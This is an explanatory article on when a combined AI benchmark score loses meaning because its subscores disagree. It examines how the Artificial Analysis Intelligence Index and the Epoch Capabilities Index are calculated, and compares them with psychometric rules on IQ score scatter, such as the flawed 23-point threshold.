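# When an AI model's overall capability score stops being meaningful because its subscores disagree

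## What a combined score claims, and how its parts can contradict it

Developers, buyers and journalists often compare AI models by a single overall score, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index. To produce one, a company or research group gives each model many tests in fields such as coding, mathematics and science, then combines the results. Schools, universities and clinics have long combined people's test results in the same way, and psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has several rules for deciding whether a total is still meaningful when its subscores disagree.

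Two hypothetical models took the same four tests, in coding, mathematics, science and handling long documents, all marked on a common scale. Model A scored 62, 61, 59 and 58, and Model B scored 95, 80, 45 and 20. Both have an overall score of 60, the plain average of the four results. A reader who knows only the overall score and guesses 60 for each of Model A's results will be off by at most two points. The same guess for Model B is off by at least 15 points on every test, and by 40 on long documents. The average is calculated correctly for both models, but it supports far fewer conclusions about Model B.

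### The basic terms

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, adds to this definition that the tasks and scoring rule together represent some ability of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the tasks are grade-school word problems, the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the right ones, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers often report the score as if it were the ability itself, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces through much of the field.

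A composite score, or total, is one number that combines several scores, like the 60 above. A subscore is one of those scores, like Model B's 80 in mathematics. Scatter is the spread among one test-taker's subscores, usually the highest minus the lowest, which is 4 points for Model A and 75 for Model B. A capability profile is the full set of subscores, read side by side. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) traces guidance on drawing up profiles of an individual's scores back to its own first edition of 1951.

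Subscores are hard to interpret without a comparison. *Subscores I* (2025), a teaching module, reproduces the score report of an examinee named Mary, who earned 12 of 30 points in mathematics and 17 of 30 in science. Mary may be weaker in mathematics, or the mathematics questions may have been harder, so the report also includes the range in which the middle half of examinees scored. Those examinees are Mary's reference population, the group used to judge whether a score is high, low or unusual.

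The same results can produce different profiles depending on what they are compared with. *How are subscores reported* describes a girl, Daisy, who always did better than average in mathematics at school. One assessment compared each of her subscores with her own overall performance. Her reading was so strong that her mathematics looked weak by comparison, and her parents took the result as evidence of a learning disability.

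Three statistics recur in every rule about scatter:

- **Standard deviation** expresses how far scores typically lie from their average. Most intelligence tests use a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.
- **Correlation** expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. Even a high correlation leaves room for gaps. If two abilities correlate at 0.9 and both use the scale just described, the gap between one test-taker's two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points. At a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 15.
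- **Reliability** is the share of the variance in a score (the square of its standard deviation) that reflects real differences between test-takers and not measurement error. A reliability of 0.90 leaves 10% to error, which on the same scale means a typical error of 4.7 points (15 × √0.10).

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to mean the consistency of scores across repeated measurements, and treats a coefficient such as 0.90 as one way of expressing it. Under either definition, a small change in score may be only measurement error. The test publisher Pearson, for example, warns clinicians that a second score within the standard error of the first is not clear evidence that a treatment worked.

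### Validity and the three uses of a total

*Validity*, the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the main professional guidance on testing in the United States, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Psychometricians no longer call the test itself valid or invalid, and evidence for one interpretation does not carry over to another.

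The chapter illustrates this with a school district that tests children before kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. If children with higher scores perform better on kindergarten tasks, the district can read the score as a prediction of readiness. It would need separate evidence to conclude that the screening does children the most good, because the children with low scores might benefit most from attending.

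A total score has three distinct uses: predicting an outcome, describing a test-taker and ranking test-takers. Scatter among the subscores can make the total unfit for one use without affecting another.

Whether a combined score predicts an outcome is a question of fact, and the outcome has to be something distinct from the test. If a buyer's job draws equally on all four skills in the example, and strength in one makes up for weakness in another, the average is a sensible predictor, and Models A and B should do about equally well. If the job consists of reading long contracts, the relevant scores are 58 and 20, and the equal totals are misleading. A total can also predict well across a hundred models, most of which have fairly even subscores, and still fail for the one whose subscores are very uneven. *Validity* cautions that a test may predict performance in each of several jobs very well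 and still not provide the information needed to decide which candidate should do which job.

Scattered subscores make a combined score least reliable when it is used to describe a model. "About 60 in everything" is a fair summary of Model A but is wrong about Model B on every test. For Model B, the total supports at most a statement about its average over these four tests with these weights.

Ranking is less simple, because it depends on how the two models compare on each test. Models A and B tie when all four tests count equally. If coding counts for 40% and the others for 20% each, Model B leads by 67 to 60.4. If long documents count for 40% instead, Model A leads by 59.6 to 52. Their order therefore depends largely on the weights. Now add a Model C with scores of 97, 85, 50 and 24. Its scatter is 73 points, nearly as large as Model B's, but it beats Model B on every test and so outranks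 it under any weights. A large scatter does not by itself make a ranking arbitrary, because the weights can change the order of two models only when each is ahead on at least one test.

Institutions often build a total score for one use and then use it for another. *Reporting Subscores from College Admission Tests* (Lyrén, 2009) describes the Swedish university admission test, which had 80 verbal and 42 quantitative questions across five subtests. Universities used only the total, and admitted about 40% of students based on it. Among applicants for an engineering degree, someone with 75 verbal and 15 quantitative points would have had the same raw total as someone with 50 and 40. This led to a proposal to use separate verbal and quantitative scores, on the assumption that they would better predict success in such programmes.

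Examinees had begun to receive their five subtest scores to show them what to work on. According to Lyrén, nobody had gathered empirical evidence that the scores could serve that purpose. He compared how well each subscore and the total score measured the skill that the subtest covered, and found three of the five subscores worth reporting.

### Reflective and formative composites

Whether disagreement among the parts counts against a total depends on what kind of total it is.

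In a reflective composite, the parts are all signs of one underlying cause. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature in the mouth, ear and armpit has three readings of one body temperature, and averages them to reduce error. If one thermometer shows 37°C and another 40°C, the average of 38.5°C is not useful, because either an instrument is faulty or the readings do not have the common cause that the nurse assumed.

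A formative composite has no such cause, and its parts and their weights define it. A consumer price index, for example, combines the prices of goods and services such as bread, rent and telephones, weighted by how much households spend on each. If bread prices rise while telephone prices fall, the index isn't wrong, because nobody assumes that one hidden cause sets both.

The reflective idea has a simple mathematical form. Kearns describes the latent factor models that social scientists have carried over from the study of human abilities to AI benchmarks. They explain many observed scores by a few unobserved capabilities plus measurement error. With only one capability, the model is:

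score on test *j* = (weight of test *j* × capability) + error on test *j*

Suppose the four tests in the example respond equally to the capability, and the error on each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Error alone would produce an average scatter of about 10 points. Model A's scatter of 4 points is therefore unremarkable, but Model B's 75 points are far more than error of this size could produce. For Model B at least, one capability plus error does not adequately explain the scores.

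Model B's differing scores don't prove that it has four separate abilities. With raw percentages, a single level of ability can produce 95 on an easy benchmark and 20 on a hard one. The common scale in the example rules out that difference in difficulty, but other explanations remain. The 95 may partly reflect memorization if the model saw the test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Kearns also lists wrong answer keys among the defects that distort scores. The 20 may reflect a requirement unrelated to the skill being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific format, which is itself hard for some models. As with the thermometers, the disagreement shows that something is wrong with reading these results as one ability, but only further investigation can show what.

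For a formative composite, the same scatter may be harmless. If a publisher claims only that 60 is the average of four results it considers equally important, Model B's profile does not contradict the claim. But the score's usefulness then depends on the choice of parts and weights. A pensioner who spends most of her income on rent and food learns little about her own cost of living from a national price index. Likewise, an average over benchmarks can be correct and still describe a model poorly for a buyer with unusual needs.

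Whether a total is reflective or formative depends on what its publisher claims it measures, since the same average can serve either purpose, and publishers are not always explicit. Readers may take an index with "intelligence" in its name as reflective even when it is only a weighted average. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 61.2% target an ability defined as a combination of sub-abilities, and 36.5% target one defined as a single whole. The larger group is not necessarily formative, since several sub-abilities may share a cause, but its size suggests that the question of whether the parts agree arises within individual benchmarks, before anyone combines them. The reviewers recommend measuring each component separately, although they accept that combining measures can be useful where no single one is adequate.

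### What the testing standards ask for

Three professional bodies publish the *Standards* jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Their collaboration dates to 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition is the newest in their *Open Access files*. A committee is revising it, and in 2026 AERA and NCME invited their members to comment on the proposed changes.

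The requirements in *Validity* that bear on totals and their parts are as follows.

| What the publisher offers | What the publisher should provide |
|---|---|
| Any score | A clear account of what the score measures, for which population and for what use, with a rationale and evidence for each interpretation (Standards 1.1 and 1.2) |
| A composite | The basis for combining the scores and for the weights (1.14) |
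| A total that supposedly measures one thing | Evidence about how the parts relate, such as a factor analysis in which one dimension dominates (1.13) |
| Subscores | Evidence that each is reliable and distinct from the others (1.14) |
| A gap between subscores, or a profile | Evidence about that particular gap or pattern (1.14) |
| A claim that a given score predicts adequate performance | The levels of performance that go with given scores (1.18) |

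The requirement about gaps is strict because the difference between two reliable subscores can be unreliable. Suppose that coding and mathematics scores each have a reliability of 0.90, have equal standard deviations, and correlate at 0.80. In classical test theory, the reliability of the gap between them is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.50. Half of the variance in the gap is then error, even though most users would find each score reliable enough on its own. The more strongly two subscores correlate, the less a small difference between them can be trusted. This limits what anyone can conclude from a profile of subscores, including critics who want to use it to challenge the total score.

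Publishers and users share responsibility for how a score is interpreted. Under Standard 1.3, a publisher should warn users about a likely interpretation that nobody has evaluated. Under Standard 1.4, a user who interprets a score in a new way has to justify the new interpretation. For AI, this means a publisher who offers an index as a ranking should explain that it may not describe any one model's abilities, and a buyer who still uses it to describe a model needs evidence for that use. The chapter sets no limit on how much subscores can differ before a total loses its meaning. It leaves that decision to professional judgement about the evidence for each use, whereas some intelligence testers have tried to set a cut-off in points.

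Publishers of AI indices are not required to follow guidance written for tests of people, and the benchmarks used in these indices often fall short of it. The review by Bean and colleagues, which covered conference papers from 2018 to 2024, found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so for most of these benchmarks, readers cannot tell from the published comparisons whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

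## How the main AI capability indices are calculated

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group, both publish the methods behind their indices. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same nine evaluations and takes a weighted average of the scores, however uneven they are. Epoch collects whatever benchmark results exist for a model and estimates the single level of capability that best accounts for them, treating any unevenness as noise around that level.

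### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The current version of the AA Index, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. Its nine evaluations fall into four categories, each worth 25% of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks | Attempts per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
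| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software to a standard its maintainers would accept | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete software and system tasks from a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
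| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research workflows from a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

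To calculate the index, Artificial Analysis multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. When it launched version 5.0 in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on CritPt. The science category contributed 0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61, or about 15 points, to the model's total of 58. The model's effort setting controls how much computation it spends on a task. It scored 58 at the highest setting and 35 at low effort, for about a tenth of the cost.

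The same percentage can mean different things in different evaluations. GDP.pdf passes an answer only if it meets all of a task's criteria, about 13 on average. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for the share of objectives completed, but none if the model breaks a rule. The best scores at launch were 33% on GDP.pdf and 78% on AutomationBench-AA, so a model with those two scores would match the leader on both despite the 45-point gap. Because raw scores from these evaluations are not on a common scale, the gap between two of them does not measure how much a model's subscores disagree.

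Some evaluations also affect the ranking more than their published weights suggest, because models' scores on them differ more widely. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science both count for 15%. At launch, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), was 18 points behind the top score on FrontierCode, which lowered its index score by 2.7 points compared with matching that top score. On Terminal-Bench-Science it was 50 points behind, which lowered its index score by 7.5 points.

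Each question also counts for more when a test set is small. Solving one more of CritPt's 40 problems on all five attempts adds 0.25 points to the index. Getting 75 more answers right on AA-Omniscience adds the same amount through its accuracy score.

Some low scores reflect the types of input a model can accept. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include images. Models that cannot take images receive only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on the full set. This could lower a text-only model's index score by as much as 2.7 points, however well it knows the subjects. The index mainly tests work with English text, and Artificial Analysis reports visual and multilingual ability separately.

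**AA-Briefcase** needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head results, as in chess. AI judges compare pairs of submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. They also check each submission against a list of requirements, and Artificial Analysis converts those results into simulated head-to-head matches. It then turns the combined rating into a score between 0 and 1:

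AA-Briefcase score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The reference model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, has a rating fixed at 1000, which gives it a score of 0.25. The highest rating at launch, 1812, became 0.656, which contributes 9.8 of the 15 available points. Each additional 100 Elo points add 0.75 to the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1000 instead, they would add 1.5, so the choice of range, like the weight, affects how much a difference in Elo changes the index.

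Elo ratings can shift as new models join the comparison. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds that model.

**AA-Omniscience** contributes two scores. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, counts for 10% of the index. The non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the rate at which the model gives false answers, counts for 5%. A model that guesses when unsure may gain accuracy and lose on non-hallucination, but a point of accuracy adds twice as much to the index as a point of non-hallucination.

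The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka uses these weights to calculate category scores for an online gallery of models. Within coding, for example, FrontierCode counts for 60% and Terminal-Bench for 40%. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0 and category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general (Raschka, 2026). The category scores average 26.05, but Raschka warns that the average and the total can differ by more for other models, because the Elo rating on a model's page can change after Artificial Analysis has frozen the rating used in the total.

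### What changed between versions 4 and 5

Version 4.0, released in January 2026, also had four categories at 25% each. In June, version 4.1 moved weight towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. The Agents category rose to 34%, Coding and Scientific Reasoning fell to 24% each, and General fell to 18%.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) brought forward parts of the planned version 5 because the leading models were improving quickly. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because it was saturated, meaning top scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

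Version 5.0 returned to four equal categories and renamed Agents as Knowledge Work. It made these changes to the tests:

- It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up 30% of the index.
- It replaced Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and CritPt with revised versions, which make up 35%.
- It kept AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which make up the remaining 35%, and halved the weight of GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%.
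- It removed GDPval-AA (professional tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts).

Evaluations with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, so it is harder for a developer to train a model on the test. Version 5.0.1 then regraded every model on CritPt with a more robust method.

None of the nine evaluations was in the index in its present form before September 2026, so a score from January and a score from November share no identical test, and the difference between them does not measure progress. The change of tests also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model. According to Artificial Analysis, that gap grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 points in version 5.0 and was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index.

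### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch has to compare models that took different tests, and a plain average would favour models that had taken only easy benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI itself as an independent product.

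The solution comes from item response theory, a set of methods for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As in the one-capability equation for reflective composites, a single ability accounts for every result, but this formula uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, which keeps expected scores between 0% and 100%.

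Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the results. If models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on a particular one, its estimated difficulty rises, and a good result on it counts as evidence of high capability.

The slope is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch compares WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

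| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper benchmark has more influence on a model's ECI. Suppose a model has been tested on only these two benchmarks, which are equally noisy, and scored 50% on each. Its ECI would be 145.4. If its ARC-AGI score were 60% instead, the best-fitting ECI would rise by about 1.7 points. The same gain on WeirdML would raise it by only about 0.6, because models of quite different capability get similar scores on WeirdML, so a modest gain there is weaker evidence of higher capability. In the AA Index, ten extra points on a given evaluation have the same effect for every model, but in the ECI their effect depends on the benchmark's slope, its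 noise and how close its difficulty is to the model's capability.

Epoch models how actual scores vary around expected ones with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ, and the standard deviation around an expected score μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). If σ is 0.10, results typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%. A benchmark whose results fit the general pattern only loosely gets a higher σ and has less influence on the index.

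The formula counts differences between a model's actual and expected scores as noise. It has no separate term for specialization, so a model's real talent for coding enters the calculation in the same way as measurement error.

The benchmark results come from several sources. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 32 benchmarks with scores from outside leaderboards and 14 with scores reported by developers, and Epoch also runs some evaluations itself. It rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero. On a test with four options per question, 25% correct becomes 0% and 62.5% becomes 50%. It leaves out benchmarks scored by Elo because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

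A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% after this rescaling to receive an ECI. Results outside that range are less informative because models with widely different capabilities could produce them, but once a model qualifies, all its results count. Two models can therefore have the same ECI based on different benchmarks. If a model is strong in coding and most of its results are from coding tests, its ECI will be higher than a balanced selection would give. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce the problem.

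The formula alone does not determine the scale, because the expected scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' ECIs are meaningful, not the values themselves. When Epoch adds data and repeats the fit, a model's ECI can shift slightly even if none of the new data is about that model.

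Every ECI except those of the two anchors, which are fixed by definition, comes with a 90% credible interval. If the statistical model is right, this range contains the AI model's capability with 90% probability. For OpenAI's o1-mini, Epoch AI gives an ECI of 136.6 and an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The interval is 5 points wide, while the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because the statistical model assumes a single scale, the interval describes uncertainty about an AI model's place on that scale and cannot show whether a single scale suits that AI model.

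### Domain-specific ECIs

Epoch also calculates separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the Math-ECI, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only each model's capability, using its results on mathematics benchmarks. It chooses the capability that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a minor adjustment to help the calculation. In Epoch's example, a model has a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Its mathematics results are those expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, and its results elsewhere are weaker.

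The mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general ECI, so the 5-point gap understates the difference between mathematics and everything else. Comparing the Math-ECI with the SWE-ECI avoids most of this overlap.

A domain-specific ECI requires only two benchmarks in the field. To estimate its uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, from the model's results in that field and recalculates the ECI each time. If there are only two results, half of the samples consist of one benchmark counted twice, so the uncertainty interval is wide whenever the two benchmarks disagree.

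Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that domain-specific values cannot show whether one field is advancing faster than another. Suppose models improve twice as fast in mathematics as in coding. The general fit has only one capability per model, so it accounts for the faster rise in mathematics scores by giving those benchmarks steeper slopes. When Epoch reuses these slopes for the Math-ECI, the larger gains in scores become ordinary gains in ECI points. According to Epoch, it also rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 in every field. The improvement between them is therefore always 20 points, and neither model's score can show a relative strength.

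Readers can still compare models within a field. They can also use the values to spot a one-off jump, or a family of models that moves from below its general level in a field to above it.

Epoch uses a different procedure for the Cyber ECI because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. It first repeats the fit using its older, non-Bayesian method, with 34 cybersecurity benchmarks added, then applies the usual domain procedure to the result. The general ECI shown beside a Cyber ECI still comes from the standard fit, so the gap between them reflects the difference in method as well as the model's skill. The Cyber ECI may also lag behind updates to the general index. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have enough cybersecurity results for a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

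### Which index is reflective and which is formative

The ECI is a reflective composite. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and says it should capture a broad underlying capability that is useful across many tasks. It also warns that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. This can happen because the method fits one value of C to all of a model's results, even when they are excellent on a few benchmarks and poor on many others.

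The ECI is calculated as if one number fully described a model. Ho and colleagues, who devised the method, write that this is "of course not the case" and that they chose the assumption for simplicity, to see whether it would still give informative results. The ECI has the form of a reflective composite, but the single capability is a working approximation.

The AA Index is a formative measure, meaning that its components define the score. Giving its four categories equal weight is a decision about what should count, so no pattern in the results could show the weights to be wrong. Artificial Analysis calls the index a "helpful synthesis" and cautions that it may not apply directly to every use.

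Artificial Analysis also has separate indices for professions, which combine many of the same evaluations but weight them by how often each capability appears in the work of the field. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations and 5% of the legal index, and neither includes a coding benchmark. These different weights make each index measure something different. If all the evaluations measured one underlying ability, the weights would affect only how precisely each index measured it.

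The index's name and some of the company's descriptions encourage readers to interpret it as reflective. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the index as a metric for assessing model intelligence and tracking AI progress. An average whose components keep changing is poorly suited to tracking progress, and in October the company launched a separate Progress Index for that purpose. The company describes the new index as an item response theory estimate of general capability, which makes it reflective, like the ECI.

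## The rule that a scattered profile makes an IQ score uninterpretable

The ECI treats unevenness among a model's results as noise, but many psychologists who give IQ tests decline to interpret a person's total score when the part scores differ too much. *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ* (Slaughter, 2023) cites a survey of 1,317 practising school psychologists, 62% of whom said they did not interpret the total when index scores (the scores for broad areas such as verbal comprehension) differed significantly.

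The best-known version of the rule sets the limit at 23 points. That number rests on a statistical mistake, and roughly 40% to 60% of ordinary test-takers reach it. Researchers have also tested the claim behind the rule, that a total score stops predicting outcomes when its subscores disagree, and found little support for it.

### The 23-point rule

Psychologists developed the rule mainly for the Wechsler tests, a family of IQ tests that includes the WISC for children and the WAIS for adults. A Roman numeral gives the edition. In the WAIS-IV, a person takes ten core subtests, each marked on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. They feed into four index scores on the usual IQ scale:

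- Verbal Comprehension (three subtests, such as Vocabulary)
- Perceptual Reasoning (three subtests, such as Block Design)
- Working Memory (two subtests, such as Digit Span)
- Processing Speed (two subtests, such as Symbol Search)

The Full Scale IQ (FSIQ) comes from the sum of the ten subtest scores and uses the same scale as the indexes.

The psychologists Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman gave the rule in their guides to the WISC-IV. The tester subtracts the lowest index score from the highest. If the difference is 23 points or more, the FSIQ does not represent a "unitary" ability, and the tester should not interpret it. Elizabeth Lichtenberger and Kaufman gave the same rule for the WAIS-IV. The standard deviation is 15 points, and the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations, or 22.5 points, rounded up. Only 6.7% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average,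 so the threshold was supposed to pick out rare profiles.

A similar rule applies within an index, where the threshold is a 5-point gap between the highest and lowest subtest scores (1.5 × 3 = 4.5, rounded up).

*The Unitary Ability of IQ and Indexes in WAIS-IV* (Orsini, Pezzuti and Hulbert, 2015) illustrates both rules. One person scores 125 for Verbal Comprehension, 115 for Perceptual Reasoning, 113 for Working Memory and 98 for Processing Speed. The range is 27 points, so the tester discards the FSIQ. Another person scores 12, 10 and 6 on the three verbal subtests. The range is 6 points, so the tester discards the Verbal Comprehension score.

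Both rules treat the total as a reflective composite, so wide disagreement among the parts is a reason to doubt it, as it was with the thermometers.

Other guides contain the same rule or a stricter one. *Does significant factor score variability render FSIQ invalid?* (2018), a psychologist's review of the research, describes the version for the KABC-II, a children's test that Kaufman co-wrote. That version also has a 23-point threshold, although the KABC-II has five part scores instead of four. James Hale and Catherine Fiorello wrote in 2004 that psychologists should "never" report an IQ when the parts vary significantly. Neither the Wechsler manuals nor those of rival tests included evidence that a total becomes invalid at any such threshold, though publishers should supply such evidence under the *Standards*.

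### The General Ability Index

For children whose index scores were too far apart, Flanagan and Kaufman recommended a substitute total, the General Ability Index (GAI). On the WISC-IV, it combines the three verbal and three perceptual subtests and leaves out working memory and processing speed. A tester can use the GAI if the verbal and perceptual indexes differ by less than 23 points. Otherwise, the tester uses the separate indexes instead.

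The GAI dates from the WISC-III, but the WISC-IV made it more important by raising the share of the FSIQ that came from working memory and processing speed from 20% to 40%. One psychologist recalled a gifted boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) whose FSIQ was 145 on the WISC-III and 115 on the WISC-IV. His school removed him from its gifted programme. The new weights probably do not explain the whole 30-point fall, since measurement error and other changes between editions also affect scores, but the case shows how much can depend on the make-up of a total.

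The choice of total also affects who qualifies for help with a learning disability. When the WISC-IV came out, most US school districts required evidence that a child's achievement was well below their ability. Suppose a child scores 82 in reading, with an FSIQ of 97 and a GAI of 105. The gap is 15 points with the FSIQ and 23 with the GAI, so a district that requires a 20-point gap would help the child only if the psychologist used the GAI. In four groups of children with learning disorders who took the WISC-IV, more than 70% had a lower FSIQ than GAI.

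The pattern also appears in adults. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?* reports that university students with specific learning disorders scored higher on the GAI than on the matching composite of working memory and processing speed. Clinical researchers still recommend the GAI for people with uneven profiles, as *Cognitive Profile Discrepancy as a Possible Predictor of Emotion Dysregulation* does when describing the Wechsler scales.

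The publisher of the WISC-IV was more cautious, warning that the GAI is not necessarily a better estimate of overall ability than the FSIQ, and that two children with the same GAI will probably perform quite differently in class if their working memory and processing speed differ. Replacing the FSIQ with the GAI changes which abilities count towards the total but does not make the child's abilities more even.

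### Why a 23-point range is common

Orsini and colleagues objected that the rule uses the wrong standard deviation. A standard deviation of 15 applies to single scores, so a threshold of 1.5 × 15 correctly identifies the 6.7% of people who score about 123 or more on one scale. But the rule concerns the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores, which has its own average and standard deviation.

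Both follow from the correlation between the indexes. Suppose that four index scores all correlate with one another at *r*. Each score can be written as the sum of two parts:

index score = part shared by all four indexes + part separate to this index

Each score has a variance of 15², or 225. The shared part accounts for *r* × 225, and the separate part for (1 − *r*) × 225. When a tester subtracts one index from another, the shared part cancels because it is the same in both. Only the separate parts affect the range, and each has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − *r*).

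For four independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest exceeds the lowest by 2.059 standard deviations on average. The expected range is therefore:

expected range = 2.059 × 15 × √(1 − *r*)

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 21.8 points, so the average person's range would be just below the threshold that supposedly marks a profile as rare and uninterpretable.

| Correlation between the four indexes | Average range | Share of people with a range of 23 points or more |
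|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.8 points | about 57% |
| 0.5 | 21.8 points | about 42% |
| 0.7 | 16.9 points | about 20% |
| 0.9 | 9.8 points | under 1% |

The same threshold therefore has very different consequences on different tests, and it would on AI benchmarks too.

The average range also grows with the number of scores, because each extra test is another chance of an unusually high or low result. With a correlation of 0.5, the average range is 12 points for two scores, 22 for four, 25 for five and 33 for ten, but the 23-point threshold stays the same.

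This favors the GAI regardless of its quality, because the tester compares four indexes before using the FSIQ but only two before using the GAI. If the indexes correlate at 0.5, about 42% of people would fail the first check and 13% the second, even if all four indexes measured ability equally well.

Orsini and colleagues used the published correlations to estimate how many people would reach the threshold in the norm samples, the representative groups that publishers test to set the scale. Researchers working with the KABC-II counted the cases directly.

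| Test and norm sample | Part scores compared | Share with a range of 23 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| WAIS-IV, United States | 4 | 38.6% (estimate) |
| WISC-IV, United States | 4 | 44% (estimate) |
| WAIS-IV, Italy | 4 | 50.4% (estimate) |
| KABC-II, United States, ages 7 to 18 | 5 | 60% (1,209 of 2,025) |

The Wechsler estimates are slightly rough. For the American WAIS-IV sample, Orsini and colleagues calculated an average range of 20.49 points with a standard deviation of 8.76, then used a normal curve to estimate the share of people with a range of 23 points or more. Ranges don't follow a normal curve exactly, because they cannot fall below zero and a few are very large. In the Italian sample, the observed scores suggest a figure nearer 45% than 50%, though both are far above the intended 6.7%.

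To correct the threshold, Orsini and colleagues applied the same 1.5 standard deviations to the distribution of ranges:

threshold = average range + 1.5 × standard deviation of the range

For the American WAIS-IV sample, this is 20.49 + 1.5 × 8.76, or 33.6, which they round up to 34 points. The Italian threshold is 38. To identify the most scattered 10% instead, a tester would use 32 points in the United States and 36 in Italy. In their example, the FSIQ of the person with a 27-point range would be interpretable under all four thresholds.

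The 5-point rule for subtests contains the same mistake but happens to be closer to the intended threshold. The corrected formula gives American thresholds of 5 points for Verbal Comprehension and 6 for Perceptual Reasoning, and Italian thresholds of 6 and 7.

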